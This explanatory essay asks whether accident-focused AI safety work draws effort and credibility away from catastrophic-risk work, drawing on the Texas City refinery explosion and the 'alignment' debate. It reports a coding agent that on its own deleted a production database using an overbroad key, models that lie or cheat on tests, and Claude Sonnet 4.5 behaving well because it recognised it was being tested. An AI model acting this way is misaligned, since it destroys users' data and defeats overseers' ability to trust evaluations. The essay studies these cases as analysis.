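# Does AI safety work on everyday accidents draw effort and credibility away from catastrophic risk?

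## What accident-focused safety work is, and what diversion would mean

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some of these harms are small, such as a chatbot telling a bereaved passenger about a discount fare that does not exist. Some researchers also fear catastrophes, in which AI systems could permanently escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Much safety work addresses the smaller harms. Some people who worry about catastrophe think this work hinders theirs, while others think it does not, or even that it helps.

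### Two kinds of work

Accident-focused work reduces the ordinary, visible failures and harms of AI products now in use. One such failure happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent (an AI system that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people who had come to pick up a car.

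Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that was working in a test environment, ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it on its own. The agent used an access key that was meant for a narrow job but gave broad powers over the company's cloud storage. The cloud provider's system didn't require confirmation before the deletion, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Accident-focused work in a case like this is mostly routine. It means adding a confirmation step, limiting each key to its intended job, and keeping backups somewhere else.

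Bad medical advice is another example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Developers try to lower such figures by training models further on factual accuracy, or by having the system look up documents in an outside database before it answers.

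Catastrophic-risk work addresses rare outcomes such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI systems. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several developers put extra safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Catastrophic-risk work also includes planning for loss of control, which the same survey defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it excludes lesser mishaps, and bases a framework for emergency response on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The PocketOS deletion did a lot of damage but would not meet the definition, because nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone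 struggled to switch the agent off.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if such a company's model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the harm must also arise from a single incident. Sixty deaths in one attack could therefore qualify, but sixty deaths across sixty separate chatbot conversations would not. Accident-focused work addresses these smaller, separate harms, which people can see as they occur. It can matter a great deal because the harms can add up to as many deaths as a catastrophe.

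Some work helps with both everyday accidents and catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues list monitoring how agents interact with outside tools as one way to make agents more reliable, and the same records would presumably help someone catch an agent evading oversight. In *PSA*, a post on how few people work on alignment (roughly, getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend), Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) allow that some of the effort to make current models behave well "might help" with more ambitious alignment too. Their example is monitoring a model's written reasoning.

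That overlap is part of why some philosophers object to the division. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a terrorist attack. They want people to weigh each project on its merits and stop drawing what they regard as arbitrary distinctions. But weighing a project on its merits means asking which harms it reduces and by how much, and the answers will be very different for a confirmation step on database deletions and a bioweapon safeguard. One can distinguish the two without ranking them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also give a good reason to care about the label, since a field's boundaries affect its research priorities and decide whom the public and politicians treat as an expert. If "AI safety" covers both kinds of work,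 a company or a government can point to plenty of it while doing very little of one kind.

### Two worries and two replies

The complaint about accident-focused work runs together two claims that need different evidence.

One form of diversion is displaced effort. A researcher who spends the year on wrong medical answers does not spend it on loss of control, a grant goes to one project and not to another, and a legislature that passes a chatbot bill may have no time left for a second AI bill that session. On this view, the accident work may be perfectly good, but it uses staff, money or legislative time that people would have put into other work.

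The other claim is about misplaced credibility, and it could hold even if no money moved. The concern is false assurance, which means taking good results on frequent, small failures as evidence about rare, large ones. This mistake is easy to make because small failures can be counted. A developer can put ten thousand medical questions to a model and learn the share of harmful answers to within about a percentage point. Nobody can run ten thousand trials of a loss of control, so people tend to rely on the measurement they have. Bengio and colleagues treat the two problems as different in kind. A loss of control would take much greater capabilities than present systems' ordinary misbehaviour requires, a propensity to use those capabilities against human oversight, and a setting that gave the system an opportunity to do so. A falling rate of bad medical answers measures none of these. The survey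 also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a long run of good test results would reveal least about a system that behaves well only under test.

A company can do better on current harms than on existential safety. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on "Current Harms" and "Existential Safety", among other headings. Anthropic got a B- and a D+, and OpenAI got a C and a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- for current harms and an F for existential safety, so a reader who saw only the first grade would misjudge the second. These grades are expert opinions, though, and the institute that collected them exists to reduce large-scale risks. "Current Harms" also covers matters well beyond product accidents, such as military use.

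The same grades fit poorly with the displacement claim. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the three highest grades for current harms and are the only companies that did not get an F on existential safety. If accident work regularly displaced work on catastrophic risk, one might expect at least one company to be strong on current harms and unusually weak on existential safety for its size. But rich companies may simply do more of everything, in which case the pattern is weak evidence about what would happen inside any one of them if its accident work grew.

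The usual reply to the displacement argument is that the budgets are separate. Companies have a commercial reason to stop their products from failing, so they would pay for that work whatever anyone thought about catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that greater reliability has led to far more commercial deployment of AI systems. The reply is most convincing for money, since a product team's budget comes out of expected sales and might never have gone to research on loss of control. It is weaker for staff, because a company may have only so many people who can do either job. It hardly works at all for lawmakers' time, because that time is limited and product revenue cannot add to it.

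A bolder reply is that accident-focused work wins allies for catastrophic-risk measures. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that coalitions form more easily when the field recognises the expertise of specialists in software security, ethics and safety engineering, and that visible short-term benefits can "legitimize and sustain" long-term spending on existential risk. Her essay draws on *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), her review with Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers, which warns that tying safety too closely to existential risk may lead people who doubt that risk to resist safety measures. An article in Noema similarly argues that attention to present concerns can align different groups' goals and also counter longer-term dangers.

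This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics, and a review of research papers cannot confirm it. Such a review can show that most published safety research deals with practical problems in existing systems, but not that a senator who votes for a chatbot bill will later vote for a bioweapon bill, or that a company with a good record on accidents will spend more on preventing catastrophe.

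The opposite complaint, that talk of extinction crowds out work on present harms, is better known. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) names Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg among those who have made it.

### A test for displacement

Suppose a company adds A staff-years to accident-focused work, where a staff-year is one person's work for one year. The displacement rate, d, is the share of that effort taken from catastrophic-risk work. The rest comes from other sources, such as new hires or engineers who were building product features. Catastrophic-risk work then loses A × d staff-years.

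It also gets something back, because some accident work helps against catastrophe. Let s be the carry-over: how much a staff-year of accident-focused work helps against catastrophe, compared with a staff-year of dedicated work. At s = 0 it does not help at all, and at s = 1 it helps just as much. The added work is then worth A × s staff-years of dedicated effort, and the net result is

change in catastrophic-risk effort = A × (s − d).

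As a hypothetical example, let A be 40 and d be 0.25, so that 10 of the 40 staff-years come from catastrophic-risk work. If s is 0.15, the 40 staff-years do as much against catastrophe as 6 dedicated ones would, a net loss of 4. If s is 0.30, they do as much as 12 would, so the same diversion of 10 staff-years produces a net gain of 2.

The direction of the effect depends only on whether s exceeds d, while the size of A determines how big the effect is. A critic therefore has to show that people moved from one kind of work to the other, and also argue that the work they moved to carries over too little to make up for it. A defender has to show more than that some of the work helps with both, since a carry-over of 0.15 still leaves a loss in the first version above.

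The replies can be stated as claims about d. If budgets are separate, d is close to zero. The claim about allies is stronger. If accident work attracts money or people that then go to catastrophic-risk work, d is negative. With A still at 40 and d at −0.1, the catastrophic-risk side would gain four staff-years, not counting the carry-over.

Nobody has measured s well, and a single figure for all accident work would hide a lot of variation, as the PocketOS fixes show. Separate backups protect a company's data but do very little against a system that tries to escape oversight. Narrow access keys probably help more against such a system, since they limit what an agent can do whether it is confused or hostile. Techzine concludes that instructions to a model guarantee nothing without limits in the infrastructure around it, and someone worried about loss of control could say the same. But a more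 capable system might look for ways around those limits, and an engineer whose job is to prevent honest mistakes has little reason to test for that.

The displacement rate is also difficult to measure because it compares what happened with what would have happened if the accident work had not grown, and there is no record of the second. Suppose that at another invented company, the catastrophic-risk team shrinks from 20 people to 12 over a year while the product-safety team grows from 30 to 70. If the eight moved across because product safety needed them, d is 8/40, or 0.2. But if all eight resigned after a quarrel with management and the forty newcomers came from outside, d is zero, and the quarrel is what needs investigating. A shrinking catastrophic-risk team is not proof of displacement unless accident-focused work received what the team lost. Even a transfer is not conclusive, because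 the company might have been about to close the team anyway.

Diversion can also happen without a catastrophic-risk team shrinking. If a team would have grown from 20 people to 30, but stays at 20 because the ten new posts went to product safety, it has ten fewer people than it would have had.

A topic's share of all papers is no better as evidence of diversion. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 28 papers on catastrophic risk among 2,182 on AI safety, or only 1.3%, in a field that grew more than thirtyfold. But a field can grow that fast through new people and new money, and one topic's share can then fall without the topic losing any researchers. Showing displacement would require knowing what the people who wrote the other 2,154 papers would have worked on instead.

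The formula also has no term for false assurance. If a government sees good accident figures and cuts its catastrophic-risk budget, the cut is lost effort, and it belongs in d if the money goes to accident work. But a company might see the same figures and release a model it would otherwise have held back. No staff-years would have moved, yet the harm could be far greater. Cases like this have to be checked separately, by looking at what people said and did because of the good results.

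Anyone who cites a case as evidence for or against diversion should be able to say which resource was at stake, who gained it, and what anyone claimed about safety as a result. The resource could be staff, money, lawmakers' time, or perhaps public attention, which researchers have at least been able to study by experiment.

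## Texas City, 2005: injury rates taken as a sign of safety from explosions

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP judged safety there mainly by the worker injury rate, which had been falling. Two inquiries later concluded that the company had taken this as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of major accidents. This is a case of false assurance in which investigators could read the company's emails, audits and budgets. Those documents also describe years of cost cutting, so some of the apparent misplaced confidence may have been unwillingness to spend money.

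### The explosion

The refinery was restarting a unit that makes ingredients for unleaded petrol. Operators pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The liquid was normally about six and a half feet deep. Twenty minutes before the explosion it had reached 158 feet, but a badly calibrated gauge showed less than nine feet and falling, according to the Board's news release *Full Board to Weigh Recommendations to OSHA, Oil Industry, BP, and Union* (2007).

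Relief valves then opened to protect the tower from the pressure. They sent the liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air, a design from the 1950s. The liquid shot out of the top and evaporated into a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably set alight. The 15 people who died were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

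### Personal safety and process safety

Refinery engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls, vehicle accidents and similar events, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and equipment failures, which can cause a fire or an explosion.

Personal hazards and explosion hazards need different controls, as the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) explains. BP set up the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, and it is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. Personal hazards tend to be close to the worker, and the protections are few and simple, such as a machine guard or training in spotting dangers. Workers can mostly apply these themselves. But nobody in the trailers could have avoided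 the vapour cloud by being careful. Their safety depended on the design of the drum, the condition of the gauges and the placement of the trailers, all of which other people controlled.

Injuries are also far more frequent than major explosions. The standard injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 2,000 employees and a rate of 1 would record about twenty injuries a year, enough to show a trend before long. If it also had a one-in-thirty chance of a major explosion each year, it would have about an even chance of going twenty years without one. If bad maintenance doubled the yearly risk to one in fifteen, that chance would still be about one in four, and the injury rate could be falling the whole time. BP's version of the rate was even less informative about severity, because it counted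 a death the same as an injury.

The Baker Panel believed that most personal and process safety accidents stem from weak management systems, so one might expect a careless company to do badly on both kinds of safety. A high injury rate may therefore be a bad sign for process safety. But a low rate offers little reassurance, because the panel also found that a good system for personal safety does not guarantee a good one for process safety, and that BP's injury rates had not predicted process safety performance at its five US refineries.

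### What BP's managers believed and what they knew

Before the explosion, BP mainly used injury rates to measure process safety at its US refineries. The Baker Panel concluded that this had created "a false sense of confidence", though it added that other companies did the same.

In July 2004 staff at the Texas City refinery told a visiting BP executive that its injury rate was its "best ever". That March a burst pipe had caused a $30 million fire, and in May a contractor had died in a fall. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, killing two of them. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

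These figures seem to have affected at least one important decision. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that senior executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. This is the best evidence of false assurance in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, because it connects the good figures to a decision not to act. But the explanation comes from an executive at the company at fault, who might well prefer it to one about money.

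The executives had plenty of information besides injury rates. In 2002 a study for the site's new director, which BP shared with its London headquarters, counted more than 80 releases of flammable material over two years and warned of a possible major accident. It also called the refinery's personal safety excellent, so anyone who read it could see that a site could do well on personal safety and still be at risk of a major accident. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks and similar releases rose from 399 a year to 607. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that major accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

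In early 2005, consultants reported that employees were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe and thought managers were "too worried about seat belts". The refinery's own business plan for that year said the site would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

Three senior BP engineers had warned of this mistake in an article on the lessons of three accidents at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. They wrote that measures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

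So BP knew about the danger despite the injury rate. The rate seems to have given executives a reassuring number to weigh against many alarming ones, when acting on those would have been expensive.

### Cost cutting or displacement?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists cost cutting, failure to invest and pressure to keep producing first among its organisational findings. Total maintenance spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco, which merged with BP in 1999. BP then set a target of cutting its refineries' fixed costs by a further 25%. Texas City nearly met this target by reducing training, fire drills, inspection staff and safety committee meetings. For 2005 BP asked for another 25% cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed.

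In 2002 engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

All of this could have happened without any spending on personal safety. In 2004 the refinery greatly expanded its programme of observing people at work, which trained nearly all employees and collected 48,000 observations that year but generally did not cover process safety. However, the deep maintenance cuts had come earlier, in the 1990s. Maintenance spending rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, though much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, so BP could have paid for both personal and process safety. The displacement rate for money in the earlier formula therefore looks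 low, and if personal safety had received nothing, the savings might have gone to profit. The Baker Panel, however, did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending for cost reasons.

The case for displacement is stronger for managers' attention. The panel found that BP had given its refineries so many new initiatives that they distracted staff from process safety. Bonuses probably made this worse. In 2003 and 2004, costs accounted for half of the bonus at Texas City and safety for 10%, and the only safety measure was the injury rate. The safety score therefore gave managers a reason to prevent falls but not leaks. But because half the bonus depended on costs, it might have been difficult to get money for new equipment even if nobody had counted injuries.

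The clearest case of everyday injuries drawing attention away from catastrophic risk was at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workers' safety. OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that this had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight*, from CBS News, reports that OSHA had carried out only one process safety inspection at the refinery, despite several fatal accidents there over 30 years. After the explosion OSHA found 301 wilful violations and fined BP $21 million.

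An OSHA inspector who spends a week at a factory with many injuries can't spend that week at a refinery with few. Only a limited number of inspectors had the training for complex process inspections, so some would have been little use at Texas City, and moving them all to refineries would have helped less than if all had been trained. Still, a low injury rate made it more likely that OSHA would inspect other sites, and BP's profits could not have prevented this kind of displacement.

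### Separate indicators

The Baker Panel recommended that BP measure process safety separately, with both lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks. Leading indicators measure conditions that could cause an accident, such as the share of equipment overdue for inspection. A refinery needs leading indicators because major accidents are rare and often have unrelated causes, so past accidents are a poor guide to future ones.

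The panel also wanted BP's board to monitor process safety, with an independent monitor reporting to it for at least five years. Information had not been reaching the company's top leaders. A 2004 summary for BP's chief executive praised advances in safety across the refining and marketing business without mentioning that year's three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City.

Much of this has since happened. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes API RP 754, an industry standard that the American Petroleum Institute published in 2010 and last revised in 2021. The standard sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The first two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the other two are for use inside a plant. BP appointed several directors to oversee process safety and began tracking fires,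 leaks and overdue inspections.

There is much less evidence that these measures prevented accidents. By 2025 the agency had successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, but that mostly shows that companies and industry bodies did what it asked. The agency also refers to a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, one of the five sites the Baker Panel had examined. In its report on that fire, the agency again warned about vessels overflowing. Neither one accident nor a few years without one can show whether the new indicators work. A fair test would compare the rate of serious releases before and after 2010, which is difficult because the industry had no common standard for counting them until then.

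Texas City's records offer a little evidence that performance measures can change behaviour. Until 2003 the bonus formula included the share of process safety tasks that the refinery finished on time. That share was 95% in 2002 and had fallen to 79% by 2004, after BP dropped it from the formula. The process safety manager linked the fall to that change.

But the refinery had kept tracking this figure, along with inspections and valve tests, and the results had little influence on how anyone ran the site. Its maintenance software also let staff close repair orders without anyone making the repairs. Managers can ignore a separate indicator, and if it affects their pay, they may meet it only on paper.

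The recommendation that remains open asks OSHA to make companies review how budget cuts, mergers and staff reductions affect safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board still rates OSHA's response unacceptable. A refinery can now report few leaks but lack the budget to fix its pipes.

### How well the comparison fits AI

These inquiries were about refineries, so applying their findings to AI requires a further inference. The US Department of Energy (2007) applied the Baker Panel's findings outside BP, telling its own sites and contractors to learn from them. But those sites already follow much the same safety principles, whereas AI is further from the original case.

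Part of the comparison fits well. A developer would repeat BP's mistake if it cited a falling rate of harmful medical answers as evidence that loss of control is unlikely, because fixing those answers does little to prevent loss of control.

Texas City also suggests how to tell which small failures matter for catastrophic risk. A leak that hurts nobody is a process safety event, because the equipment that failed also helps to prevent explosions. A fatal fall does far more harm but is usually a matter of personal safety. The PocketOS deletion looks more like a leak than a fall, because the access key involved had excessive permissions that would also be useful to a hostile agent. A chatbot that invents a discount fare is more like a worker who slips. If so, work on accidents like the PocketOS deletion carries over more to catastrophic risk, and counting them may give some warning of it.

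The comparison with AI is weaker here because the danger at the refinery was better understood than loss of control of an AI system. People at Texas City knew that flammable vapour could explode. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and the tower had overfilled to some degree in most previous startups. AI researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and therefore about which events would count as early signs of one. Biological weapons are a closer match to the refinery, since people understand the harm and developers can test how much help a model gives.

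This difference helps both sides of the argument. BP's leak figures contradicted its injury figures, and a director who asked for both would have seen the problem. An AI company with good accident figures may have nothing comparable to check them against, which makes false assurance harder to correct. But the explosion proved to investigators that the injury rate had been a bad guide to explosion risk. Critics of AI accident figures have no such proof for loss of control, so they have to argue from how the failures work.

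AI also has two measurement problems that a refinery does not. Some models can distinguish a test from real use. Some AI safety scores also improve as models become generally more capable, whereas a refinery's injury rate does not fall just because the plant can process more oil.

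## The dispute over calling well-behaved products "aligned"

At Texas City, the word "safety" covered both falls and explosions. The word "alignment" is similarly ambiguous in AI research. Some researchers use it for the unsolved problem of keeping AI systems far more capable than people from turning against them. Many people also use it for getting today's chatbots to follow instructions and behave politely. Since 2022, several researchers have publicly argued about whether calling a polite chatbot aligned harms work on more dangerous systems.

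### Inoffensive chatbots and a backlash

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, began the argument in 2022 with a short post, *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. He defined alignment as getting AI systems to try to do what their designers want. He worried that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely cautious chatbots, and that people would come to see these as the field's main achievement. People who found the chatbots irritating might then turn against all alignment research, including research on preventing human extinction.

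On Christiano's definition, such a backlash would be misdirected. A chatbot is aligned whether it writes a sex scene or refuses to, provided it does so because its designer wants it to. The irritated user is objecting to the designer's choice. But users mostly see the refusal, and if the company calls that alignment, they have little reason to distinguish alignment from the designer's choice. Christiano feared that small, annoying successes would make people trust the field too little, which is the opposite of false assurance.

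Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with the prediction but not with any suggestion that existential safety is separate from near-term applications. He gave three reasons for working on problems such as self-driving cars, recommender systems and AI weapons. The first was that their harms matter in themselves, as poor health and poverty do. That is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't show whether the work helps or hinders efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

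His second reason was that people can later use what they learn from near-term problems. Making self-driving cars safe would require better ways of noticing and handling unusual situations. A good recommender system would have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI would establish definitions of harm and ways to seek redress, and the resulting bureaucracy might also slow the release of risky systems. In the earlier formula, Casper was claiming that the carry-over, s, is high.

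Third, Casper argued that the work wins allies, which would make the displacement rate, d, negative. People who work on present harms have many of the same opponents as people who worry about extinction, and he thought the two groups should help each other politically. He considered it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglecting near-term work caused more hostility to alignment than inoffensive chatbots did, but his only evidence was the growing number of critics and several conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt that the field had dismissed them.

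One commenter was thinking of a different audience, the engineers building AI. If they are the people who most need persuading, and many of them regard campaigners on AI bias as scolds, the field could lose its influence over them by allying with the campaigners. Casper had written that being more popular has virtually no downside, but gaining popularity with one group can alienate another. Neither he nor the commenter had a survey to show which group mattered more.

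Christiano agreed with most of Casper's reply. He thought some near-term applications might deserve to be top priorities for altruists, but he wanted people to know what his own research was for. He was working on "mechanistic anomaly detection", roughly a way of noticing when a model produces a normal-looking answer for abnormal reasons. A reviewer who took this for a way to prevent car crashes would find many of his technical choices odd, and he thought trying to satisfy that reviewer would make the research worse. He also expected the right rules for catastrophic AI risk to be very different from those for autonomous weapons or discrimination, so he doubted that much of the law would carry over.

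Casper and Christiano then argued about whether finding hidden misalignment takes different tools from finding ordinary bugs. Casper could not think of a tool that would find the misalignment but miss the bugs, since any misaligned model must have some inputs that make it behave badly. Christiano named two faults that a self-driving car is unlikely to have. A model might report what a person would say instead of what it knows to be true, or it might recognise a test and behave well only until the test ended. Another commenter said that an unsafe car usually drives badly because it can't drive well enough, not because it chooses to, so a lie detector would not improve it.

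Casper answered that the technique inside the lie detector could have other uses, which brought the two sides closer. Making the general technique more reliable would help with both cars and deceptive models, while tuning it to catch lies would mostly help with lies. Projects within one line of research can therefore differ a great deal in how much they help with other problems, and readers can't judge this from a project's title.

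### What "alignment" has come to mean

By 2026 the complaint had shifted from public irritation to complacency among researchers. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) traces the word "alignment" to about 2014 and, tentatively, to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this account, it meant working out how to build minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than people. AI companies and much of the safety field increasingly use it to mean making systems do roughly what their users ask, which is a much easier problem.

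Christiano has defined alignment in more than one way. His *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research he wanted to fund, defines it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests" and offers funding for work on existential risk rather than short-term problems. An obedient chatbot would not meet that definition, but it could meet the one in his 2022 post.

A commenter on the 2026 post had tried to resist the change but found it hopeless, because so many people had an incentive to weaken the word's meaning. The term "AI safety" has a similar history. A commenter on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* thinks that reserving it for existential risk is "a bit doomed", since anyone who makes AI systems safer will naturally call the work AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the term to cover every harm from AI, would presumably welcome this broader use.

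The 2026 post gives four reasons why product alignment gets more attention than superintelligence alignment:

- It is close to what AI companies already do well, so they can more easily hire for it and judge the results.
- Researchers can run an experiment and see what happens, whereas a failed experiment on a superintelligent system might kill them.
- It makes products more useful and so brings in money.
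- Funders can more easily tell whether a project is likely to succeed.

These are all reasons to expect displacement, since they would lead a company, a funder or a young researcher to choose product work even if everyone involved cared mainly about catastrophe. They don't show how often this happens. The author guesses that only some tens of people worldwide work on the central problems, but a low count alone is not evidence of displacement.

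The post also claims that progress on products is giving much of the field a false sense of security. Its author thinks that ordinary experiments become unreliable when the subject is more capable than the experimenter, because the subject may know about the experiment and fake the data. If so, good results from today's models would be weak evidence about later ones.

Prominent researchers at AI companies do not sound especially complacent. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* that the problem of aligning superintelligence remains open. His colleague Evan Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* two months earlier. But Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike making the same point to a wider audience, and its title suggests that some people believe the opposite. Leike also says he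 is more optimistic than he has ever been, partly because current products have improved. If the 2026 post is right, this inference from better products to optimism is the one to worry about, though Leike makes it openly and gives his reasons.

The post's comments include some good objections. Its author had argued that a system is not truly aligned if someone can use it to write code that breaks other models' safeguards. One commenter replied that a safety researcher might need that code to study the attack, so a model that always refused would be useless for defence. The same commenter asked why present methods should fail on stronger models, when each new model might hold its principles more deeply than the last. The author conceded that the post had not explained this. Another reader asked what evidence there was that the methods would succeed, arguing that companies should have to show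 a system is safe before they build it.

A third commenter suggested replacing "product" and "superintelligence" with "local" and "asymptotic". Local alignment holds within conditions that people have tested or analysed. Asymptotic alignment requires some justified confidence that a system will become more trustworthy as it does more work. The author accepted these terms as more exact, and they are also fairer to companies. Another reader noted that Anthropic trains its models to refuse some instructions. "Product alignment" therefore understates what the company is attempting, though it may still have achieved only local alignment.

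A stronger charge is that fixing visible faults does harm. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. He expects them to hold back an AI system while legible problems remain unsolved. Solving those problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. On this view s can be negative, and accident-focused work could increase the risk of catastrophe even if it took no staff or money from other work.

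Dai's argument depends on visible faults delaying releases. A commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". That is only one case, and a fault that threatened customers' own data might have hurt xAI more. But if buyers will put up with a fault that obvious, fixing it does little to speed up deployment, and Dai's argument is much weaker.

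### Would companies pay for it anyway?

Effective altruists, who try to give money where it will do the most good, favour problems that are neglected, meaning that few others are paying to solve them. Applied to AI safety, this becomes an argument against charitable grants for much of the work on current models:

1. A grant does more good if it pays for work that would not otherwise happen.
2. Much research that people began because of existential risk has turned into testing, monitoring and correcting current models.
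3. Companies need that work in order to sell their products, so they would pay for it anyway.
4. A grant for it therefore adds little and mostly saves the companies money.
5. Research on systems far more capable than people has no such customer, so the same grant would achieve more there.

The drift in the second step need not involve cynicism. A researcher decides that catastrophe from advanced AI is the most important problem, then that alignment is the most important thing to work on, and then to align the models that already exist. A few years later, the researcher may be doing much the same job as a company's own product-safety staff. Finding out how often this happens would require counting grants and staff.

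The third step is the weakest. Companies do have some incentive. Reboot, an online magazine, observed in a 2023 essay on alignment that OpenAI and Anthropic face legal liability for their products and have to protect their market share. Leike's account also suggests that companies can fix faults quickly. Early in 2025, one Anthropic model was prone to cheating on programming tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Within about six months, the major developers' models had improved a lot on Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges the result.

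But those companies had already released models with the faults. Commercial motives don't fully explain the improvement either. Leike had written an internal memo because he was nervous about where the faults might lead. If people who fear catastrophe did much of the repair work, the improvement doesn't show what companies would have done for profit alone.

Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that fall on people who aren't their customers. A recommender system that holds users' attention may earn more by giving them what they seem to want than by giving them what they would want on reflection. Buyers may also be unable to check a developer's claims about a model. Independent testing is then valuable, but the developer has little reason to fund it.

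Faults that persist may do so because they are hard to fix, not because nobody is paying to fix them. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models are still far from the reliability and security that high-stakes uses require. He lists dishonesty and vulnerability to deliberate attack among the unsolved problems. Companies have strong reasons to solve both, so more charitable money might make little difference.

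The third step therefore holds best for faults that paying customers notice and dislike, and is much weaker for independent testing and for harms to people who aren't customers. A funder who accepts the argument has good reason to stop funding work on a chatbot's everyday reliability, but not to stop funding all research on current models.

The xAI contract makes it hard to combine this argument with Dai's. If visible faults delay sales, companies will pay to fix them, but fixing them also hastens deployment. If they don't delay sales, accident work is less likely to hasten deployment, but companies may neglect it, so a grant could add something.

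For company budgets, the argument supports the defenders' view that almost none of the money spent on accident work would otherwise have gone to catastrophic-risk research. But critics can still be right about a charity that funds accident work out of money for existential risk, because all of that money would otherwise have gone to catastrophic-risk research.

### The case for testing on real systems

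Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models, has made perhaps the best recent case for research on current systems. His talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to problems it could test on today's models. The team explains the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers fool themselves easily, so each project needs a task with a measurable result that would count as progress towards a goal for future systems.

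The team learned this partly from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. For a long time it judged these tools by how accurately the parts could reproduce the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for safety. When the team tried the tools on practical tasks, it found that they mostly lacked one expected advantage, better performance on unfamiliar data. It then made the tools a lower priority, and it doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence without the practical tests.

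The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They used a simple method derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and far more elaborate sparse autoencoders did no better.

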